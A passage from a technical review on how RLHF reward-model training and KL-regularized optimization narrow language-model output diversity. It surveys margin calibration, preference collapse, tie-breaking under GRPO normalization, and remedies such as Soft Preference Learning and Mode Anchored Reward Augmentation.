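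Thies and colleagues also measured calibration on RewardBench 2 by converting each reward model's scores for four candidate responses into the probability that each is best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. They had to leave out the benchmark's "Ties" category because it doesn't fit a test with a single best answer, so the measurement excludes the prompts that matter most for variety. They leave the effect of calibration on fine-tuned language models to future work.

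The comparison with human votes is less favorable. Zhang and colleagues found that Skywork's average probability on ties was 0.76, which corresponds to a margin of about 1.15. The calibrated margin would be 0, although random error accounts for some of that gap.

### Limiting the spread of scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues propose batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), which adds a multiple of the squared average reward in each training batch to the Bradley-Terry loss to prevent extreme scores. The penalty alone doesn't limit margins. Scores of 10 and −10 average to zero and incur no penalty, so the loss on a pair labelled only once still keeps falling as its margin grows. The paper gives a gradient that pulls each response in proportion to its own score, but that is the gradient of a penalty on the individual squared scores. The gradient of the squared average is the same for every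 score in the batch.

BSR still had useful effects in their experiments. Hidden-state lengths varied less, perhaps because an extreme score that nothing else in the batch offsets does increase the penalty. They also trained policies on both kinds of reward model and scored them with a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for true preferences. The gold score stopped improving in the last half of training with the plain Bradley-Terry model but kept rising with BSR.

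On RM-Bench, a test that includes pairs with subtle differences, the strongest BSR setting raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered accuracy on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. The overall score barely changed. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that separates obvious cases less sharply.

They used a weaker setting for their final policies. The average response length on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 1,337, compared with 2,180 for the policy trained on a plain Bradley-Terry model, and the length-adjusted win rate was 9.0%, compared with 8.4%. These experiments test accuracy and over-optimization (a policy gaining reward without getting better by the true standard), but they don't measure how much the responses differ from one another.

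Hong, Lee and colleagues also tried losses that act on the margin more directly. A loss that widened margins did worse than plain Bradley-Terry training throughout. A hinge loss, which stops rewarding a larger margin once it reaches a set value, sometimes did better on responses from unfamiliar models. Dividing each margin by the overall size of the two scores, which caps it at about 1.4, did worse in every setting. Limiting margins can help accuracy, but a hard limit may also remove useful information.

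### Losses with a finite best margin

Label smoothing treats each recorded choice as slightly uncertain. The chosen response gets a target probability of 1 − ε instead of 1, so the best margin becomes log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 when ε = 0.1. Getting the correct margin for a 60% preference would take ε = 0.4, which would be far too much for a factual question.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares smoothed and plain Bradley-Terry training. For a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, smoothing raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 61.1% to 65.8%. On the paper's other general preference test, accuracy was 65.7% with smoothing and 66.0% without. The comparison measures ranking accuracy, not how varied a trained policy's outputs are.

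*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) uses a prior instead. Its reward model takes N example comparisons that illustrate the preference it should apply, then gives each response a utility and a confidence score. The difference in utilities sets the predicted preference probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The loss also penalizes the model, with weight λ/N, for moving away from a uniform prior, under which every possible level of agreement is equally likely.

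The loss for a pair provably has a unique, finite optimum. The prior counts as one vote for each response, N labeled examples add N/λ votes for the winner, and the best margin is the log of the ratio of votes. With λ = 0.1 and one example, the ratio is 11 to 1, so the best margin is log 11, or 2.40. Label smoothing with ε = 1/12 gives the same margin. The prior allows considerable confidence when there are more examples. With 16, the ratio is 161 to 1 and the best margin is 5.08.

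The table compares the best margins under these losses if the network can fit each pair separately. In the IPO row, the comparison policy chooses the two responses equally often.

| Training loss | One label | Many labels, 60% agree | Many labels, 95% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | no finite value | 0.41 | 2.94 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| Uniform prior, λ = 0.1, N = 1 | 2.40 | 0.34 | 1.95 |
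| IPO | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The alternatives keep the margin from growing without limit, but they can't recover how strongly people agree. When each pair has only one label, each of them gives a divisive pair the same margin as a nearly unanimous one.

To test calibration, Hong, Tang and Wang reversed the preferred response in a fraction of the examples and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference on the same fraction of new pairs. On a set of safety comparisons with 32 examples, the two fractions differed by an average of 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model given the same kind of examples and 0.10 for their model. Without the prior, their model's gap was 0.25, so the prior seems to account for most of the improvement. But this test only measures which response wins, so a model could pass it perfectly even if all its margins were far too large.

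They also used the reward model for reinforcement learning on mathematics. The policy solved 53.8% of MATH500 problems, compared with 51.4% for one trained with a larger Bradley-Terry reward model and 50.4% for one trained with an answer checker. They measured accuracy and reward over-optimization, but not the diversity of the solutions. The reward in these runs was the utility multiplied by a function of the confidence score, so the theorem's limit on the preference probability didn't directly limit the reward margins.

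Recording ties keeps information that a forced choice discards. In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry model with a third outcome, a tie, which is most likely when the two scores are equal. A tie label therefore pulls the margin between the scores towards 0. A win label still has no finite best margin, so training can still exaggerate a slight preference that an annotator records as a win. Davidson's model was a method for ranking items, so his work did not measure the effect of ties on the diversity of a language model's outputs.

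Repeated labels for the same comparison address the cause most directly, provided that developers keep all the votes. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains language-model judges on these votes to predict the proportion of annotators who prefer each response. When each comparison has only one label, it uses scoring rules that give judges the highest average reward when their stated probability is correct. Neither training objective includes the diversity of a policy later trained on the judges' probabilities.

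Even several labels per pair may not prevent this overstatement by themselves. If 60% of annotators prefer one response, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree 28% of the time, and five will all agree about 9% of the time. When they all agree, plain Bradley-Terry training has no finite best margin for that pair. Adding one imaginary vote to each side keeps the best margin finite. A 3–0 result becomes 4–1, for a margin of 1.39, and a 2–1 result becomes 3–2, for a margin of 0.41.

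## How a modest preference becomes near certainty in the trained policy

A policy can become very narrow even when the reward model's margins are accurate. If a reward model predicted exactly how many people prefer each response, the optimal KL-regularized policy would still produce the majority's choice nearly every time at the values of β developers typically use.

### From 80% to 99.9999%

Slocum and colleagues prove this for two responses. Let p be the share of people who prefer A to B. A calibrated Bradley-Terry reward model gives A a margin of log(p / (1 − p)). The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by exp(margin / β), and the exponential undoes the logarithm:

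π_opt(A) / π_opt(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The probability of each response is proportional to its reference probability times s^(1/β), where s is the share of people who prefer that response. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100.

In their example, β is 0.1 and 80% of people prefer A, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the reference model has no preference, the odds under the optimal policy are 4^10, or about a million to 1, so the policy gives A 99.9999% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other splits.

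| People who prefer A | A's share, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 0.1, a 60–40 preference becomes odds of about 58 to 1. Training the reward model on single labels can also inflate the margin. If the margin grows from 0.41 to 3, the odds become exp(30), or about 10^13 to 1.

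The result extends to more than two responses if p is the share of people who like a response best. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. With β at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy would recommend a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

Removing the KL penalty would reduce variety further, although some researchers attribute the loss of variety to it. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would always give the top-scoring response, even if only 51% of people preferred it. The penalty is the only part of the objective that favors variety, and when its coefficient β is small, it is too weak to preserve a 60–40 split.

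### The pull of the reference model

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, also assume an oracle reward, one that represents human preferences perfectly. They focus on the other factor in the formula, the reference odds. At β = 1 the exponent has no effect, but the policy still matches people's preferences only if the reference model gives the responses equal probability.

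Suppose a prompt asks for a drink suggestion, and the possible answers are coffee and tea. 60% of people prefer tea, but the reference model suggests coffee 95% of the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy suggests tea only 7% of the time. At β = 0.1, it suggests tea 75% of the time. A β of about 0.12 would match the 60% preference, but a pair of answers with different reference odds would need a different β.

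If the reference model favours one of two responses strongly enough, the policy almost never gives the other, no matter how many people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove the reference model's influence.

Lopsided reference odds are common because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of about one half, a response 20 tokens longer is about a million times less likely. Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two older open models. The reference model usually assigned one of the two responses nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread.

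Ratios like these make the policy look narrower than it is. There are far more long responses than short ones, so long responses can be common as a group even though each is very unlikely. A user who asks for a drink cares whether tea comes up at all, not how likely any particular sentence about tea is.

### Matching the reward model's preferences

To remove both distortions, Xiao and colleagues look for a different term to add to the reward. They want the optimal policy to give each response a probability of exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r), the reward model's estimate of how often people would like that response best. They call this preference matching.

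Call the new term R(π(y)). At the maximum of Σ π(y)[r(y) + R(π(y))], the reward plus the derivative of πR(π) must be the same for every response. Under the target policy, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. The derivative of πR(π) must therefore be −log π plus a constant, and integrating gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The constants C₁ and C₂ do not affect which policy is best. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The new objective is therefore the average reward plus the entropy, where the entropy has a weight of 1 and there is no reference model. Under this objective, a 60–40 preference stays 60–40 in the best policy. The policy also reproduces the reward model's errors, so an inflated reward margin of 3 becomes a 95–5 split.

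Applied directly, the method produced unnatural text. One response from Llama-2-7B repeated "thank" hundreds of times. Perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict, was about 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues suspect this happens because there are so many meaningless strings. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 strings of ten tokens. If each nonsense string scored 20 points lower than a good answer, it would be about 500 million times less likely, but nonsense strings together would still have most of the probability.

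Their practical version, conditional preference matching, uses the entropy term only where the reference probability is above a threshold and keeps the KL penalty elsewhere. They tested thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A whole response almost never has a probability that high, so the threshold presumably applies to individual tokens, although the theorem is about whole responses.

Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B were both trained on HH-RLHF, the dataset behind the Dr. Amelia stories. The preference matching divergence is the KL divergence between the policy's relative preference for two responses and the reward model's, averaged over prompts. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, it was 2.23 with standard RLHF and 1.57 with the new method; for OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1, it was 1.16 and 0.68.

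The policies still didn't match the reward model closely. A policy that favored one response 99 to 1 when the reward model was split 60–40 would have a divergence of only about 0.46. The OPT-1.3B result also has an odd target, because β rescales the reward in these experiments. At β = 0.1, the policy is trained to match scores ten times as large as the reward model's own. Xiao and colleagues argue that rescaling may correct a poorly fitted reward model. At β = 1, with no rescaling, the divergence for OPT-1.3B fell from 1.17 to 0.89.

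The experiments show better agreement with the reward model on pairs of responses, but the outputs did not become more varied by the paper's own measure. Llama-2-7B's entropy was 1.05 after standard RLHF and 0.79 in the run that reduced its divergence to 1.57. Its average response length rose from 108 to 254.

### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but separate the two things that the KL penalty does. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy produces text that the reference model finds unlikely, minus the policy's entropy. The usual penalty gives both parts the weight β. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives the entropy its own weight, α, and maximizes

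average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α). With two responses and a calibrated reward, p is raised to the power 1/α instead of 1/β. When α = β, this is ordinary RLHF. When α = 1, the policy reproduces the split in people's preferences, apart from any remaining influence of the reference model.

Raising α also weakens the reference model's preferences. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025), which applies the same split to programming agents, points out that responses the reference model rarely gives then gain extra probability. If α is twice β, reference odds of 100 to 1 between two equally rewarded responses shrink to 10 to 1. This helps if the rarer response is a good story about Dr. Okafor, but not if it is nonsense.

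The ratio α/β acts as a temperature for whole responses, and Slocum and colleagues call it the global temperature. Raising the ordinary sampling temperature flattens the probabilities of each token separately. If the most likely next token has a probability of 60% and forty others have 1% each, a temperature of 1.4 raises the combined share of the forty from 40% to 68%. Over a long response, the policy is then almost certain to choose some bad tokens. Raising the global temperature flattens the distribution over complete responses but keeps their order, so the most likely response stays the most likely.

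To test SPL in conversation, Slocum and colleagues repeated the training that produced the Dr. Amelia stories, keeping β at 0.1 but using larger values of α. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 new prompts. They used three measures of diversity (embedding distance and two ratings by GPT-4o-mini) and three of quality (win rate on Arena-Hard, the score from a separate reward model, and cross-entropy with the reference model). SPL had a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with ordinary temperature for all nine pairs of measures. For six of the pairs, it also beat DPO combined with min-p, top-p or top-k sampling, which exclude unlikely tokens.

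At a global temperature of 2, the stories about a doctor and a family member included a Dr. Alanna with her mother and a Dr. Emma Hughes with her sister. The second story also mentions a Brenden without explaining who he is. Quality fell as the temperature rose, but even at a global temperature of 11 most outputs made sense.

Full proportional representation would need a global temperature of 10 in these experiments, but Slocum and colleagues found that values between 1 and 10 worked best. At 2, the sharpening is weaker, but the formula still turns an 80–20 preference into a 99.9% probability of the majority's choice.

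### When several attempts help

Slocum and colleagues also gave policies up to 128 attempts at each mathematics problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. For this test, they started from a supervised Mistral-7B model and trained it on UltraFeedback. The problems came from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which contains harder ones. They classed a GSM8K problem as "hard" if Mistral-7B-Instruct needed more than 64 attempts to solve it.

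| Problems | Attempts | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | SPL, global temperature 1.1 | SPL, global temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| GSM8K, hard | 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| GSM8K, medium | 1 | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| GSM8K, medium | 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| MATH, hard | 128 | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |
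| MATH, medium | 128 | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |

SPL's best results on hard problems came with many attempts. On hard GSM8K problems, it matched DPO's 128-attempt result with 84 attempts, partly because 30–40% of DPO's solutions repeated earlier ones. But the best global temperature differed between the two datasets, and a temperature of 1.2 did worse than DPO on hard GSM8K problems. DPO also did better on medium problems, where its most likely approach was often right. When both methods were combined with min-p sampling, DPO did better on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did better on hard MATH problems.

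Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, instead reduced the entropy weight by 10%. Entropy fell from 1.32 to 1.11, and the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 59.6% to 60.9%. The GSM8K score rose from 26.4% to 28.8%, although scores varied by about two points between training runs. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a higher entropy weight gave better results when the policy had more than 100 attempts. Omura and colleagues think this is because programming problems usually have many valid solutions.

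### Should a policy match the spread of preferences?

If 80% of annotators pick the right capital of New Zealand, a policy that matched their split would be wrong 20% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore want the policy to match annotators' preferences only on prompts that have no single correct answer.

Matching has a drawback even on questions of taste. If 60% of users prefer A and the policy doesn't know who is asking, always giving A satisfies 60% of them. Matching their preferences, by giving A 60% of the time and B 40%, satisfies only 52%. With two responses per user, always giving A still satisfies 60%, but independent draws from the matching policy give 76% of users at least one response they prefer. Showing one of each would satisfy everyone. The case for matching is therefore strongest when users see several responses, or when it matters that a minority view appears at all.

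Variety is also useful if someone will select among the responses later. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers a reward that combines several criteria, such as helpfulness and style, with fixed weights. When β is small, the policy concentrates on the responses that are best under those weights. A person with different priorities is then better served by a system that selects among responses afterwards using that person's own weights.

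Even perfect matching would not guarantee a variety of ideas. If there are nine ways to suggest coffee and one way to suggest tea, all with the same score, a perfectly matched policy suggests tea only 10% of the time. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) criticize entropy terms, including the one that Xiao and colleagues use, because they don't depend on the meaning of the responses. A policy that produced a thousand differently worded stories about Dr. Amelia and her father would have high entropy.

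Disagreement may also be partly noise. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF and say much of it is probably random. If everyone prefers A but annotators choose the wrong response 20% of the time, the data will be split 80–20. A small β then corrects the errors, much as a majority vote would.

That argument justifies some sharpening, but much less than β = 0.1 produces. With the same 20% error rate, a true 60–40 preference would appear as 56–44. A β of about 0.6 would restore the 60–40 split, while β = 0.1 would turn it into 92–8.

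Zhang and colleagues also found reasons to take disagreement seriously. They identified the likely causes of disagreements between annotators, allowing more than one per pair. Over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Differences in length played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. A disagreement with a plausible cause could still come from carelessness. Asking the same annotators to judge the same pairs again would test this more directly.

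### How close training gets to the optimum

Odds of 10^13 to 1 describe an ideal policy, and trained policies can be far from it. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive the same odds formula and use it to measure the gap. The four preference-trained models they tested assigned a higher probability to the response annotators preferred than to the one they rejected in only 40–42% of pairs. With perfect optimization, the median over a range of β values would have been 93–99%. Adjusting for response length raised the models' figures to 53–54%, still well below the corresponding ideal medians of 73–98%.

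Chen and colleagues find that DPO rarely reverses the reference model's ranking of two responses, even when that ranking is only mildly wrong. But their test uses fixed responses from a dataset, so a policy could do badly on it and still become much narrower in the responses it generates itself. The repeated Dr. Amelia stories show that this can happen.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar describe how the odds would change in an idealized form of training that adjusts the probabilities directly. Let u be the change in the log odds of two responses since training began, and m their reward margin. With a KL penalty, the rate of change of u is m − βu, so after time t

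u = (m / β) × (1 − e^(−βt))

At first, u grows at about the rate m, whatever the value of β. The penalty has more effect as u approaches its limit, m/β. For a 60–40 preference with β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the majority's choice has a share of 60% at t = 1, 83% at t = 5 and 93% at t = 10, and its share approaches 98.3% as training continues. Stopping early therefore works like using a larger β. Xiao and colleagues point out that early stopping can't remove the bias completely, because training still moves towards a biased target.

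Real training can be even slower when the margins are small. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The limit grows as the rewards of likely responses become less varied, in proportion to their variance to the power −1/3. Making every margin ten times smaller cuts the variance a hundredfold and raises the limit about 4.6 times. In a short training run, modest preferences may therefore stay well below the near certainty that the formula predicts, while inflated margins give the policy a stronger training signal from the start.

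## Equal and nearly equal rewards: how ties are broken

When people split 60–40 between two answers, training exaggerates their preference. On many prompts, though, people have hardly any preference. A user who asks for a random number, a name for a cat or a story about a doctor would be equally happy with many answers. The optimal policy must still divide its probability among those answers, and the formula for the KL-regularized optimum determines how much each one gets.

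GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) worked out what the formula implies for such cases in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They found that even with unlimited computing power and a perfect optimizer, the policy would often give nearly all its probability to one kind of good answer at common settings. This is called "mode collapse".

### The reference model decides exact ties

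Taking logarithms of the rule for the optimal policy's odds gives

log [π_opt(a) / π_opt(b)] = log [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] + (r(a) − r(b)) / β

If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero for any β, and the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds. Suppose a prompt asks for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and the reference model answers "1" nine times as often as "2". If both answers receive the same reward, the optimal policy also answers "1" nine times as often.

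The same holds for verifiable rewards, which typically give every correct answer a 1 and every wrong answer a 0. At the optimum, the ratio between the probabilities of a rare correct answer and a common one is the same as under the reference model. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change this ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a toy policy that chooses among 100 tokens. After 3,000 training steps, with β from 0.0001 to 0.25, the policy never favored the correct tokens that were unlikely under the reference model.

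Whether this counts as collapse depends on the reference model. If the reference model spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers, the optimum does too. When rewards are exactly tied, the objective preserves any narrowness the reference model has among the correct answers but doesn't add to it.

### A gap of one hundredth

Exact ties are rare with a learned reward model because it scores each text to many decimal places. If "2" scores 0.01 higher than "1" and β is 0.001, the difference divided by β is 10, so the odds of "2" over "1" rise by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. The table shows how often the optimal policy answers "2" when the reference model does so 10% of the time.

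| Reward of "2" minus reward of "1" | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 9% | 4% | 0.0005% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0022 | 10% | 12% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 11% | 23% | 99.96% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value for the KL coefficient. At that setting, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward response would become more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

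No reward model is accurate to the second decimal place, so its errors effectively determine which answer wins. Suppose the two integers deserve the same score, but each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. At β = 0.001, the initially rarer answer would become the more common one on about 44% of such prompts. On about 87% of them, one answer would be more than ten times as common as the other. Best-of-n also breaks near-ties in favor of the higher score, but the size of the gap doesn't affect its choice.

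This assumes that the scorer's error is fixed, so that the same text always gets the same wrong score, as it does from a reward model. A language-model judge that samples its verdict adds new noise at every call, but the optimal policy depends only on the average verdict. This noise therefore cannot break ties at the optimum, though it can during a training run of ordinary length.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026, conference version) states that the optimal policy tends to concentrate on a "single high-reward region". That region covers a narrow range of scores. At β = 0.001, if a response scores 0.007 below the best one, its probability relative to the best one's is about 1,000 times lower than under the reference model. With a top score of 1, responses at 0.98 and at 0 both have negligible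 probability. When many responses tie for the top score, the region is narrow because the reference model strongly favors some of them.

As with coffee and tea, a well-chosen β can balance the two terms for only one pair at a time. In another toy example, two good answers have rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the reference model finds the lower-scoring answer about 6.7 times as likely. The formula predicts equal probabilities at β = 0.132. Consistent with this, the trained policy preferred the lower-scoring answer at β = 0.15 and the higher-scoring one at β = 0.10.

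### Why forward KL does not settle it

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL divergence. Swapping its arguments gives the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which becomes very large if the policy gives very low probability to anything that the reference model often produces. A language model is flexible enough to match a target with several peaks under either divergence, so the range of its outputs depends on the shape of the target. Textbooks describe reverse KL as seeking a single peak and forward KL as covering all of them, but GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this intuition comes from fitting distributions that are too simple to match their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks.

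With a forward KL penalty, the optimal policy is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. Two responses with equal rewards have the same denominator, so odds of 9 to 1 again stay 9 to 1.

This formula splits near-ties less extremely than the reverse penalty does. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, with a reward gap of 0.01 and β at 0.001, it gives shares of about 95% and 5%. The odds are 20 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 under the reverse penalty. A gap of 0.1 raises the odds to about 200 to 1. The lower-scoring response keeps a little probability, but a meaningless difference in score still gives the other response most of it.

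Li et al. (2026) are more optimistic in *The Choice of Divergence*, where they call the choice of divergence a powerful tool for building more diverse reasoning models. The calculation partly supports this, since a user who draws 20 responses would probably see the 5% answer at least once but would almost certainly not see one with a probability of 1 in 22,000. However, a forward penalty cannot help a correct answer that the reference model almost never gives.

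### Trained policies can narrow more than the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues also ran the random-integer task on a real model, Qwen2.5-3B. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They tried both kinds of KL penalty with several values of β and several random seeds. Most runs reached nearly the full reward. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the starting model already favored.

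The formula for exact ties predicts that "1" keeps its lead, but it doesn't explain why "2" disappears or why a run would settle on the answer that started out less likely. Something in the training process must add to the narrowing.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows one such process in a small simulation with three equally correct tokens. Training used GRPO, which scores responses relative to their group. Even when all three tokens start equally likely, a finite sample contains more of one than of the others. The update then raises that token's probability more, so it appears more often in the next sample. The log odds between the leading token and the rest grew steadily during training. Once a token almost never appeared in samples, it received almost no training signal and could not recover. Unequal starting probabilities made the collapse faster and more predictable.

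A KL penalty pulls the odds between outputs with equal rewards back towards those of the reference model, but at β = 0.001 the pull is weak. For exact ties, the optimum is therefore the best case, and chance in sampling can make the policy narrower than that.

### Group normalization turns small gaps into large ones

GRPO also magnifies the differences between nearly equal rewards, because it rescales every group's rewards to the same spread. Five responses that score 0.9000, 0.9025, 0.9050, 0.9075 and 0.9100 get normalized rewards, called advantages, of −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. Five responses that score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 get the same advantages. In a group of two, the higher-scoring response always gets 1 and the other gets −1, however small the difference between their scores.

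If all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. As *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, so the rewards have no effect on the policy. But if the rewards differ by even a thousandth, the advantages can be as large as they would be for a wide gap. (Some code adds a small constant to the standard deviation, which damps only gaps of about that size or smaller.) With rewards of 0 and 1, ties are common because a group's answers are often all right or all wrong. A learned scorer almost never gives every answer the same reward, so nearly every group changes the policy.

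How much of that movement is noise depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* models the variance of a group's scores as the variance of true quality plus the variance of the scorer's errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, noise makes up about 0.1% of the variance when the standard deviation of true quality is 0.3, and about 92% when it is 0.003. The division scales both groups to the same size. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, with noisy rewards, the error in GRPO's estimate of the gradient (the direction in which a training step moves the policy) has a lower limit inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards.

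### Evidence from learned scorers

The clearest demonstration comes from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that learned reward models often gave nearly identical scores to similar images made from the same prompt. Dividing by the small spread in scores then magnified these differences into what they call an "illusory advantage". As training went on, the scores kept rising while the images got worse. One reward model, HPSv2, drove the generator towards oversaturated colors, and another, UnifiedReward, towards unnaturally dark pictures. The generator was mainly learning the reward models' small but consistent biases. A drift towards the same look on every prompt also reduces diversity across prompts.

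Scores for text can bunch together too. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on open-ended tasks such as travel planning, with a language model as the scorer. As the agents improved, their attempts became more alike, and scores within a group fell into a narrow band such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. For one query, they scored the same attempts repeatedly, and the scores varied about as much from one repetition to the next as between attempts. This can reinforce the narrowing, because a narrower policy produces more similar responses, their scores become a weaker guide to which is better, and normalization keeps the updates just as large.

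Both papers replace scores with comparisons. Wang and colleagues reward each image with the share of the other images it beats, which raised the overall result on their own benchmark by 5.84%, and *ArenaRL* ranks attempts in a knockout tournament. Comparing responses side by side can make the ordering more reliable. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) had a judge assess the same fixed responses several times, and the variance of a response's reward was 0.026 when the judge scored responses one at a time and 0.016 when it ranked them together. But a ranking discards the size of the gaps in quality. Five nearly identical images, if the comparisons put them in a consistent order, get win rates of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the same as five images of very different quality. Such methods make the right response more likely to win a near-tie, but they don't reduce the margin by which it wins.

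*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) goes further. It warns that GRPO may reinforce some responses at random when noise exceeds the real differences between them, so it adds a loss that widens the gaps between rewards. This loss has no effect when the scores are exactly equal. The paper also argues that noise averages out over the training data. That may well protect average quality, but it doesn't protect variety, because the noise on each prompt can still favor one of several equally good responses.

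Dropping the division raised variety only slightly in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave an average of 5.28 distinct answers per prompt before training, 2.08 after ordinary GRPO, and 2.28 after GRPO without the division, a recovery of about 6% of the loss. The division probably contributes to narrowing in that setting, but most of the narrowing has other causes.

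Dropping the division can also do harm. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Removing the division from ordinary GRPO lowered average accuracy from 30.2% to 29.3% and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76% to zero. When rewards measure different things, the division may help the policy learn from the weaker reward.

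### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues take another approach. Since the log odds depend only on the rewards, the reference probabilities and β, one can adjust the rewards until the odds come out even. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adds a few lines to an ordinary training loop:

1. Sample a batch of responses and score them.
2. Set a threshold τ. Any response that scores τ or more counts as good.
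3. Choose as the anchor z the good response with the highest probability under the reference model.
4. Replace the reward of every good response y with r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]. Leave all other rewards alone.
5. Update the policy with the new rewards.

In the random-integer example, both answers score 1, so the more common answer, "1", is the anchor and keeps its reward. The answer "2" gets a bonus of 0.001 × log 9, or about 0.0022. At β = 0.001, this bonus multiplies the odds of "2" by 9, which cancels the reference model's 9-to-1 odds in favor of "1" and leaves an even split, shown as the 50% entry in the table above.

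The method handles near-ties in the same step. If "1" scores 1.00, "2" scores 0.99 and the threshold τ is 0.98, both rewards start from the anchor's 1.00, so the 0.01 gap disappears. At the optimum, all responses above the threshold have the same probability, and any gain a response below it makes relative to the reference model comes only from its own reward.

The bonus is tiny, so it matters how the training algorithm handles small differences. In a group with nine answers of "1" and one of "2", GRPO's division by the standard deviation would turn the 0.0022 bonus into an advantage of 3 for "2" and −0.33 for each "1", whatever the value of β. This would push the model toward "2" much harder than the theory calls for. GX-Chen and colleagues used an RLOO-style algorithm in their chat experiment. It compares each reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

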